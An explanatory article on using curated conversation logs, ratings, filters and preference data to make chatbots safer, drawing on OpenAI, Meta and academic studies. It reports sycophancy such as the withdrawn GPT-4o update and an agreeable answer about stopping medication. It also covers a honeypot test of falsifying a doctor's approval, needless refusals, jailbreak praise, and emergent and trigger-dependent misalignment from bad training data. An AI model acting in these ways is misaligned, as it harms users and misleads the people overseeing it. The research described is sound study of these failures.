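# Whether curated conversation logs can steer model behaviour toward safer outputs

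## What are curated conversation logs, and how do they enter training?

A conversation log is a stored exchange between a user and a chatbot, together with any rating or follow-up the user gave. Developers curate these logs by choosing, removing, correcting or ranking exchanges before training a model on them. They do this partly for safety, so that the model less often gives dangerous advice, helps with a crime or flatters someone into a bad decision. How well this works depends a good deal on what the developer does with each conversation.

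A user tells a chatbot that they have felt well for a month and asks whether they can stop taking their prescribed blood-pressure tablets. The model replies that this sounds reasonable, since the user knows their own body best. This answer is pleasant but bad, since the user may feel well because the tablets work, and stopping some blood-pressure drugs abruptly can be dangerous. A better answer would explain both points, ask whether side effects prompted the question, and advise the user to talk to their doctor or a pharmacist before changing anything.

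### How a chatbot is made

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Given the question about the tablets, it might produce advice, another question, or an argument between forum users, because all of these follow such questions on the web.

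Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this for ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to reproduce given answers, in this case a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses (rollouts) to prompts. The training system rates these responses and updates the model's weights to make highly rated ones more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

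The ratings combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's document on intended behaviour), and whether users like it. These can conflict, so their relative weighting matters. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of two scores. The agreeable answer about the tablets gets 0.9 for user approval and 0.2 for safety, and the careful answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the careful answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.1. If approval counts three times as much as safety, the agreeable answer scores higher, 2.9 to 2.4, and training pushes the model towards bad medical advice even though nobody told it to give any.

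Developers also post-train models repeatedly. In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. Conversations with one version can therefore be used to train the next.

### One conversation, four treatments

A developer's simplest option is to drop the exchange about the tablets. The filter might be a list of forbidden phrases, a small classifier, or an LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade or filter conversations. Removing the exchange keeps training from rewarding the bad answer but doesn't supply a good one, so the model's behaviour on the question depends on the rest of its training.

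A reviewer could instead keep the user's question and replace the reply with the careful one. The corrected exchange then goes into SFT, where the model learns to reproduce the new answer word by word. Google partly works this way. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether the Gemini chatbot's replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. The replacement can also come from a model. In self-training, a developer trains a model on selected answers that the model or an earlier version of it produced. In the tablets example, the developer could sample twenty answers and keep the one an LLM judge rates safest.

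The third treatment keeps both replies. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled by which is better, so here the careful answer is labelled "better" and the agreeable one "worse". Unlike SFT on the corrected answer alone, training on the pair also shows the model what to avoid. Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers to guide further training. Alternatively, they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

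In the fourth case the user, relieved, presses the thumbs-up button, and the developer stores the conversation with that rating even though the answer was bad. The rating doesn't show whether the answer was right or just what the user hoped to hear. If the developer selects well-rated chats for SFT, or turns ratings into a reward signal, training will make the agreeable answer more likely. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example of data its models can learn from. OpenAI added these ratings as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model was excessively flattering.

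The same stored exchange can thus push a model towards caution, push it towards agreement, or do nothing at all.

### Where the conversations come from

Ordinary consumer conversations are the most obvious source, and they contain plenty of material like the question about the tablets. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot, although 82% of those surveyed rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than email or social media posts.

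Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on public collections of conversations between people and language models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large release of one such collection, WildChat, as covering OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Another, LMSYS-Chat-1M, holds about a million conversations with a range of models from the same early period. The models in both are now several generations old, which makes the collections less useful for studying current failures. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo) describes a newer effort, the AI Observatory, which is a public platform for real conversations. Its co-lead, Anka Reuel, complains that no independent source can corroborate the companies' own usage reports.

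Red-team dialogues are conversations in which people try to make a model misbehave. A red teamer might press the model about the tablets for ten turns, claim to be a nurse, or ask how to hide the decision from a spouse. Ordinary traffic may contain few such attempts, and a developer may want examples before a real attack. OpenAI says it incorporates feedback from red teamers, AI trainers, employees, and users whose settings permit it.

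Models can also write conversations, including the user's side. Suh and colleagues tested this by training a small assistant on dialogues in which another language model played the user. Two LLM judges scored each finished dialogue from 0 to 10, and the average served as the reward. When the simulated user was simply a chat model told to play the part, participants in a 283-person study preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is statistically no better than chance. When the researchers first fine-tuned the simulator on real users' messages from WildChat, the figure rose to 58%. They argue that role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. The experiment measured which assistant people preferred, not which was safer, but it gives a reason to be wary of invented dialogues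 that aren't based on real ones.

It is hard to establish how much of each source goes into a commercial model. California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to disclose information in 12 categories. The law firm Goodwin (2026) treats the first filings, by OpenAI and Anthropic, as early guides for other developers. PYMNTS reports that both companies list user-provided, human-generated and synthetic data, but neither identifies any specific dataset.

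### Who trains on consumer chats, and who reads them

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most required users to opt out if they objected, and some offered no way to do so. The finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's policy at that date. According to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, before the company changed its policy in late August 2025, it trained on chats only if users had explicitly opted in.

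By late 2026 the difference has mostly disappeared. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, a policy that its *How your data is used to improve model performance* restated in March 2026. Microsoft also lets Copilot users opt out. Google trains on Gemini chats while its Keep Activity setting is on, and in March 2025 it described the corresponding setting as on by default for adults. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training sources. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a training setting that users must decide on to continue using its Claude chatbot. But The Decoder pointed out that the pop-up for existing users showed a large "Accept" button above a small switch already set to "on". Users who click "Accept" without changing the switch agree to training and to having their data stored for five years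 instead of 30 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers by default, so their logs probably say more about private life than about work inside companies.

Rating a response can make a conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation around the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When a user with Keep Activity off submits feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Even if the user with the blood-pressure tablets had opted out, their relieved thumbs-up would still make the exchange available for training. Developers may therefore get only the conversations that these users felt strongly enough to rate.

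People read some of this material. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and critique the replies. The article draws on leaked internal documents, which show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests) and to stop presenting itself as human-like. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it concedes that sensitive details get through. OpenAI states in its help pages that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve models unless the user has opted out. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Google keeps reviewed chats for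 up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Smith (2025) recounts that contract workers at Meta told Business Insider they saw unredacted personal data more often than on comparable projects for other companies.

### What "safer" means when someone measures it

The most common measure is the rate of harmful answers. Evaluators give the model a fixed set of risky prompts and calculate the share of replies that a person or an LLM judge marks as harmful. If 12 of 200 questions about stopping medicines get a reply like the agreeable one, the rate is 6%. The rate means little unless readers know which prompts were used, because a model can do well on blunt requests but badly on friendly, half-decided questions like the tablet user's.

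A model can reach a zero rate of unsafe answers by refusing everything, so evaluators also measure how often it refuses harmless prompts that sound risky. For example, a user who asks whether to take the tablets before or after breakfast should get an answer. If curation lowers the rate of unsafe answers from 6% to 1% but raises the rate of needless refusals from 3% to 30%, the developer has mostly taught the model to avoid the subject.

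Honeypot evaluations test something neither rate measures: how a model behaves when it acts on someone's behalf, with access to files, email or other software. They give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. For example, a model managing prescription renewals for a clinic might have a target to meet and find that it could mark a doctor's approval as received when none has arrived. The evaluators count how often it does so. A model could fail this test even if its advice about blood pressure is faultless.

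Developers have not treated these kinds of failure equally. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harms by malicious users, with further tests of high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. It had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block a launch, and it committed to changing this.

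### Why one example can change many answers

Training on the corrected answer about the tablets changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts. The model does not store the answer separately and look it up when someone asks again.

A little calculus shows the consequence. Write $p(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ for its weights. One simple step of SFT on that example moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that makes the answer likelier:

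$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \, \nabla \log p(y|x)$$

For some other prompt $x'$ and answer $y'$, the log-probability then changes by approximately

$$\eta \, \nabla \log p(y'|x') \cdot \nabla \log p(y|x)$$

The product is positive when the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways, and training the model on one then makes the other more likely too. If the product is close to zero, training on one answer barely changes how likely the other is, and if it is negative, the other becomes less likely.

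Developers hope the blood-pressure tablet example will also make the model careful about antidepressants and insulin, which the example never mentioned. But the model might equally start telling people to see a doctor before they stop taking a vitamin pill. If the agreeable answer went into training with its thumbs-up, the model may also agree more readily with users on other subjects, such as those who have half decided to leave a job or lend a stranger money. An evaluator who asks only about blood-pressure tablets would miss these changes.

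## What do users' conversations tell a developer about safe behaviour?

Few users press a rating button. When Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the American public in 2022, users rated fewer than 5% of its messages (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*). Developers therefore also look for implicit feedback, which is approval or dissatisfaction they infer from what a user says next. If the user with the blood-pressure tablets replies, "But isn't it risky to stop all at once?", the developer can infer that the first answer left something out, although a reply of "Great, thanks!" would be as ambiguous as a thumbs-up.

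### How much feedback the logs hold

At Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in the public WildChat collection. First requests made up 27.07% of the messages and new requests another 40.40%. In 26.51%, the user retried an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or a missing detail, and in 4.77% the user retried without adding anything. Only 1.25% were praise. Retries with feedback were much more common later in conversations, making up 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn.

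A retry doesn't always mean the answer was bad, since people also think of new requirements once they see a draft. This partly explains why other counts differ. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat and classed 17% of the follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and the rest as neither. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, labelled every user message after the first, and got much higher figures. In the 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. But they counted any rephrased request or request for more detail as negative feedback. All three teams found that praise is rare.

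Labelling a million conversations by hand is impractical, so Liu and colleagues tested whether a cheap model could do it. They gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and asked it to label each user message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. It was right 55.4% of the time. When it only had to spot feedback of any kind, it found 35.9% of the cases, and 61.1% of the messages it picked out were feedback. It did better on short extracts that always ended in feedback, where it found 69.2%. The human annotators agreed with one another fairly well, so their labels weren't the main problem. Stronger models probably do better. Peng and colleagues used a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and found few errors when they checked a sample of the messages it had marked as positive or negative. However, about 14% of those it had marked as neutral were related follow-up questions that might also have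 carried some feedback.

### What users praise

Liu and colleagues found a reason not to simply train a model on the answers that users praised. From each of the two collections, they took 1,000 prompts that came before praise, 1,000 that came before negative feedback and 1,000 at random, and scored them with Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. In both collections, the prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read them, they saw that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests that it could have refused. Many of the prompts followed by praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to keep going.

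The difference was small, and a prompt's toxicity score doesn't measure how much harm the answer could do. The finding shows that users' praise can reward unsafe answers, but not how much damage this does in training.

Peng and colleagues provide a better estimate from the opposite case, in which users complain about a correct refusal. They trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies, each scored from 1 to 4 based on the user's reaction. Before training, they had gpt-oss-120b search the complaints for cases where the model had been right to refuse. It found about 572, roughly 0.3% of the data, and they corrected those labels. They then trained a second reward model without the correction and tested whether each model scored a refusal above an answer to a dangerous request. The model trained on the corrected labels scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, and the other did so 28.5%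 of the time, far worse than guessing.

Liu and colleagues put refusals at under 1% of replies in WildChat, so the 572 labels, though few, may have been a large part of what the reward model learned about refusing. They also found that refusals were about as common before praise as before complaints, so a developer who looked only at such averages would have missed the problem.

The correction lowered the reward model's accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. The corrected reward model was better overall, but a chatbot trained on its scores might refuse more than it should. Peng and colleagues used the reward model to train a chatbot, but they tested the chatbot on mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and writing, not on safety.

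### Telling helpful users from hostile ones

Some users mislead the model on purpose, so Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) set out a plan to filter the data by user before training on it. The method came from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which tested ways to separate "helpers" from "trolls".

In one experiment, researchers took messages that crowdworkers had labelled as safe or unsafe and divided them among imaginary users. Half of these users were helpers, who kept the correct labels, and half were trolls, who flipped 80% of theirs. A small classifier trained only on the helpers' data misclassified 4% of a clean test set. When the trolls' data was included in training, the error rate was 31%.

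The best filter assessed users as well as individual messages. It split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and compared the classifier's predictions with users' labels in the held-out part. After repeating this for every part, it removed all data from users whose labels disagreed with the classifier too often, and only the disagreeing labels from the remaining users. This reduced the error to 12%, compared with 19% for a filter that assessed only individual messages. Removing every false label gave an error of 8%, but this is possible only when researchers already know which labels are false. Filtering by user also worked better than filtering by message on 527 real messages from the BlenderBot 3 deployment.

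None of the filters worked against the users Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who write only subtly unsafe messages and mark all of them as safe. The classifier made errors on 21% of the test set without any filter and on 28% with the filter that had worked best against ordinary trolls. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of this kind of message, so the classifier had little to compare the trolls' labels with. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot and then praises the result similarly leaves a log in which unsafe material has a good rating.

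Meta used these ideas in BlenderBot 3x, the 2023 successor to BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues collected more than 353,000 conversations. Using a safety classifier, they estimated that about 70% of participants had ordinary conversations, while the other 30% baited the bot or sent it toxic messages. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's replies in the hostile conversations to be inappropriate, against 0.59% in ordinary ones. Because the hostile conversations had a higher rate of the failures that the developers wanted to fix, the team kept the bot's bad replies from them as examples of what to avoid. It did not take examples of good replies from users who had written unsafe messages.

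Well-meaning users were not very reliable either. Crowdworkers thought 45.8% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate were good. Users also flagged only about 0.1% of the bot's replies as inappropriate, while crowdworkers who rated a sample put the true share at 1.1%. A reward model trained on users' ratings agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test replies, and removing suspect users raised this only to 82.0%. Training on crowdworkers' ratings instead raised it to 88.8%. Some of that advantage must come from crowdworkers having labelled the test replies too, but paying people to judge replies clearly helped more than filtering out trolls.

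Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the finished model's replies as good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The safety gain is less certain than the gain in quality, because the drop amounts to a handful of replies across 213 conversations. Those conversations were also all harmless up to the point where the model replied, so the result is weak evidence of how it behaves when someone provokes it.

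### When a long conversation counts as a good one

Another early idea was to ignore ratings and treat continued conversation as a sign of quality. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried several versions of this on the BlenderBot data. They trained separate classifiers to predict whether the user would reply, whether the reply would be long, and whether it would sound positive or joyful. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate responses to each message, and the researchers kept the one that the classifier being tested scored highest.

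Choosing the replies most likely to get any response raised the share of controversial ones from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. The researchers suggest that the bot was provoking people into answering. Crowdworkers didn't like these replies any better than the originals.

Aiming for responses of at least 20 words produced replies that crowdworkers preferred to the originals by 12 percentage points, but 12.5% of those replies were unfriendly. A developer who measured only preference would have judged this version the best. Aiming for joyful responses cut controversial replies to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and crowdworkers still preferred the result by 9.5 points. Pang and colleagues warn that a bot which avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that people need to discuss. Pleasing users is also risky, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

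### Learning from what the user asked for

Newer methods rely less on whether the user was pleased and more on what the user wanted changed. Jin and colleagues developed two such methods. Both start with a user profile, a short summary of a person's preferences that a language model writes from their past conversations. A profile might record that the person likes statistics and short answers.

Their first method, "user-guided rewrites", works on the 26.51% of messages in which users try again with feedback:

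1. The model rewrites its earlier answer to take account of the feedback.
2. A reward model scores both versions with the user profile in view, and the researchers discard the rewrite if it scores lower than the original. A further filter removes low-quality examples.
3. The remaining pairs become preference data, with the rewrite labelled as better.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, again with the user profile in view.

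In the second method, "user-based rewards", the model writes 64 answers to a request, and the reward model scores them against the user profile. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. This method doesn't need a follow-up message.

The researchers applied both methods to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. An LLM judge compared its answers with ChatGPT's original replies to the same WildChat users. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons. When the model was also given the user's profile at test time, it won 54.9% after training on rewrites and 52.5% after training on user-based rewards. Ten study participants preferred the trained models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

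On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction-following, user-based rewards raised the win rate from 20.9% to 77.9%. But a control version that ignored the user profile reached 77.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from ordinary training with a reward model.

The filtering mattered even more. Training on rewrites improved the model by 23.4 points on the WildChat comparison and 17.7 points on standard tests with filtering, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. Jin and colleagues attribute the small gains without filtering to poor prompts, harmful feedback, and feedback that contradicts what the user asked for earlier. The raw feedback was of little use until the researchers filtered it, largely with a reward model that came from outside the project and didn't depend on that feedback.

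The paper does not measure safety. Its tests cover personalization, instruction-following and reasoning, and none counts harmful answers or needless refusals. The paper does mention that conversations contain jailbreak attempts, and says they need careful handling.

Other recent methods also use the content of the reply. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) has a language model turn users' replies into explicit instructions, and then revise the first answer to follow them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a rewritten answer altogether. They show the model the user's follow-up message $o$ and ask how likely it would have been to write each fragment $y_i$ of its original answer to $x$ if it had seen that message in advance. The difference between this and the original probability is the training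 signal:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the fragment. If $A_i$ is negative, training makes the fragment less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The signal then makes the extra words less likely.

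Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations in this way raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3 to 51.9. Those conversations came from a subset chosen because users had given feedback in them. With conversations picked at random, the score rose only to 50.7. Plain SFT on the logged answers cut the score of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9 to 18.9, probably because older and weaker models had written many of those answers.

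These researchers didn't test safety either, and they acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a well-meant correction from a hostile one. For example, "Just answer the question" is useful feedback on a rambling reply, but after a refusal to explain how to make a weapon, it would push the model toward giving the explanation.

### Finding the failure and knowing the right answer

Complaints are most useful for finding where the model fails. Using them to produce a better answer is much harder, as the training experiments by Liu and colleagues show. They took conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write one set of new answers after seeing the original answer and the complaint, and another set from the user's request alone. They then used SFT to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers.

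On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, using the complaint sometimes helped. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 after training on answers that used the complaint and 6.38 after training on fresh ones. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, both models did worse with the complaint. Vicuna scored 23.4 with it and 28.0 without it, and Mistral scored 31.8 and 51.7. Training on fresh answers to randomly chosen requests worked at least as well on WildBench as using fresh answers to the requests that had drawn complaints. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that encourages praised answers and discourages criticised ones, and it lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection and 24.3 with the other. Both benchmarks measure general quality, so these results don't show how the training affected harmful answers.

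Xu and colleagues ran a safety test of this kind on a smaller version of BlenderBot. In the most hostile conversations, a safety classifier rated 64.2% of the original model's replies as safe. After training on replies that the reward model had labelled good or bad, the figure was 59.8%. Adding unsafe replies as examples to avoid raised it only to 64.8%, and the model often became incoherent. The researchers thought the model had learned what not to say without learning what to say instead.

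Giving the model a safe reply for those situations raised the figure to 99.4%, but the model then used this reply in harmless conversations too. The researchers fixed this by varying the wording to suit the topic and training the model not to use such replies when the conversation was safe. The share of acceptable replies was then 99.6%, with no loss in the reward model's overall score. The classifier that produced this figure had also helped to choose the training examples, so 99.6% is probably too high. In its safe replies, the model also did little more than call the subject sensitive and suggest another one. That is reasonable when someone is trying to provoke a chatbot, but it wouldn't help a person asking about blood-pressure tablets.

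A log may not show a failure that the user didn't notice. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models each night on the day's attempts that a separate model had judged successful from users' reactions. In one setting, simulated customers asked for help with tasks but couldn't see whether the model had completed them. The judging model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had said thank you.

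The user with the tablets is in the same position. They don't know that stopping suddenly can be dangerous, so they have no reason to complain about an answer that leaves it out. Someone who does know, such as a pharmacist, would have to read the exchange and add the warning before the developer could use it to teach the model a safer answer.

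## What does filtering remove, and what gets through?

Developers can't have experts such as pharmacists read a million conversations, so software does most of the checking. A classifier or an LLM judge scores each conversation on how harmful it looks, and the developer flags those above a chosen threshold.

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, built such a filter from LLaMA-2-Chat, an older Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests. They showed it a conversation and asked whether it would be safe to write the next turn. If the model gave "no" a probability of at least 0.5, the filter flagged the conversation. They averaged the result over ten wordings of the question, because small changes in phrasing can change a model's answer.

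### The arithmetic of one pass

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 replies, of which 0.5% are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Kept | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |

Filtering cuts the harmful share from 0.5% to about 0.05%, but only 31% of the replies it removes are harmful. Harmless replies are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake outnumber all the harmful replies. Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more harmful replies but also remove more harmless ones. If the filter caught 98% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, then in a set of one million replies it would miss 100 harmful replies and remove 49,750 harmless ones.

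Even if a filter removes only 1% of the harmless data, most of what it wrongly removes is probably about sensitive subjects. A careful answer about stopping blood-pressure tablets has to mention danger, so a classifier may rate it as more harmful than an answer that simply agrees with the user.

The 500 harmful replies that get through will also contain a disproportionate share of the kinds the filter is worst at catching. Cheruvu and colleagues tested Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, on three kinds of bad reply. It caught 84% of the replies that agreed with a toxic message and 51% of those that expressed a biased opinion, but only 20% of those that overlooked a user's distress, such as hints of self-harm. OpenAI's moderation tool also did worst on the last kind, catching 37%. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 harmful replies overlooked a user's distress and the filter caught 20% of them. It could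 still catch 90% of all harmful replies, but 320 of the 500 it missed would be of this kind.

### Dropping, correcting or penalising

Cheruvu and colleagues compared dropping, correcting and penalising flagged replies. They trained three chatbots on friendly small talk mixed with toxic conversations, then sent each one 1,000 toxic messages and counted its toxic replies. The table gives the percentages for the largest chatbot, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, when their own filter did the flagging. The "harder cases" are the three kinds of reply described above.

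| Training data | Offensive language | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic replies added | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic replies left in | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged replies dropped | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced with one stock apology | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Flagged replies replaced with tailored, kind answers | 7.1% | 7.6% |

Removing the data that the filter flagged had surprisingly little effect, probably because the chatbot then had few good examples of how to answer a hostile message. The harmless data was small talk, so many of the remaining replies to hostile messages must have been toxic ones that the filter missed.

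The same could happen in the million replies. Suppose 6,000 of the users' messages invite a harmful reply, as the question about the tablets does, and the model answered 5,000 of them badly. If the filter drops 4,500 of the bad answers and keeps all 1,000 good ones, 500 bad answers remain, which is a third of the remaining examples for such messages. If the developer corrects the 4,500 instead of dropping them, the share is about 8%. In both cases, about 0.05% of all the remaining replies are harmful.

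Penalising toxic replies worked best when combined with correction. Cheruvu and colleagues used DPO to make the corrected reply more likely than the toxic one. On the harder cases, this cut toxic replies to 3.2% when the chatbot had already trained on the corrections, but to 30.9% when it hadn't. Meta's BlenderBot team had met a similar problem when it trained a model on what to avoid without giving it a safe reply. DPO also helped when the filter was poor. When OpenAI's moderation tool did the flagging, tailored corrections alone left 27.5% of replies to offensive messages toxic, and adding DPO cut this to 15.4%.

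These chatbots are small and old. Toxic replies made up 10% or 30% of their training data, far more than a developer should find in a filtered log. The classifier that graded them missed about 40% of toxic replies in its own test, so the true rates are probably higher.

The stock apology did best in the table, but the table doesn't show what happens when the filter is wrong. It wrongly flags 9,950 harmless replies out of the million. Dropping them only loses some data, but replacing them with an apology trains the model to dodge reasonable questions, and using them as negative examples trains it to avoid good answers. So a developer can drop replies on weak evidence, but should have a more reliable check before penalising them.

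### Bad examples that spread

The remaining 500 replies make up one in 2,000 of the data, but they may have a disproportionate effect if the model learns more from them than to repeat them. The main reason to suspect this is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* (2025) quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers, as putting the rate of such answers to neutral, open-ended questions at about 20%, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. Models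 trained on only 500 different examples rarely behaved this way.

The researchers also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model misbehave broadly in the original tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. The model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would secretly give insecure code to a user who trusted it.

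*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found support for this explanation inside GPT-4o. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into distinct patterns. One pattern was strongest in text spoken by morally dubious characters, and it was more active in every misaligned model the team examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models and linked them to web stories about villains and domination. Because a model learns these characters during pretraining, filtering conversations can only remove examples that bring them out, not the characters themselves.

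Wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as insecure code. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder for filters to catch.

### How much bad data is too much?

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions in sets of 6,000 examples. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. Even 25% is about 500 times the share that remains after filtering in the worked example. However, the villain-like pattern was already more active at 5%, when the behavioural test showed no misbehaviour.

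Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* how a test can miss the problem. They trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the usual open-ended questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned after training on 20% insecure code, and some misalignment appeared with just 5% insecure code.

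Their other experiments had similar results. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. One of the original controls was also more misaligned than it had appeared. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was presented as class material.

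Developers should test the model on prompts that resemble the content the filter is worst at catching. If the filter often misses bad advice about medicines, general questions about ethics may not reveal what the model learned from that advice.

Other researchers have found effects at lower shares, though less consistently. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical advice to ordinary instruction data and tested whether models under pressure would contradict what they said when asked plainly. With 1% bad data, the honesty score fell by 25% from its original level for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a separate test, Llama showed no clear increase in deception until the share reached 30%. Its deception rate was lower with 5% bad data than with none (21.1% against 25.7%), so differences of a few points on that test probably mean little.

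Larger models may not be safer. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) corrupted at least a quarter of the training answers for 23 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The more capable models were more likely to learn the false answers. They still wrote grammatical sentences, so a check on writing quality would not have exposed the problem.

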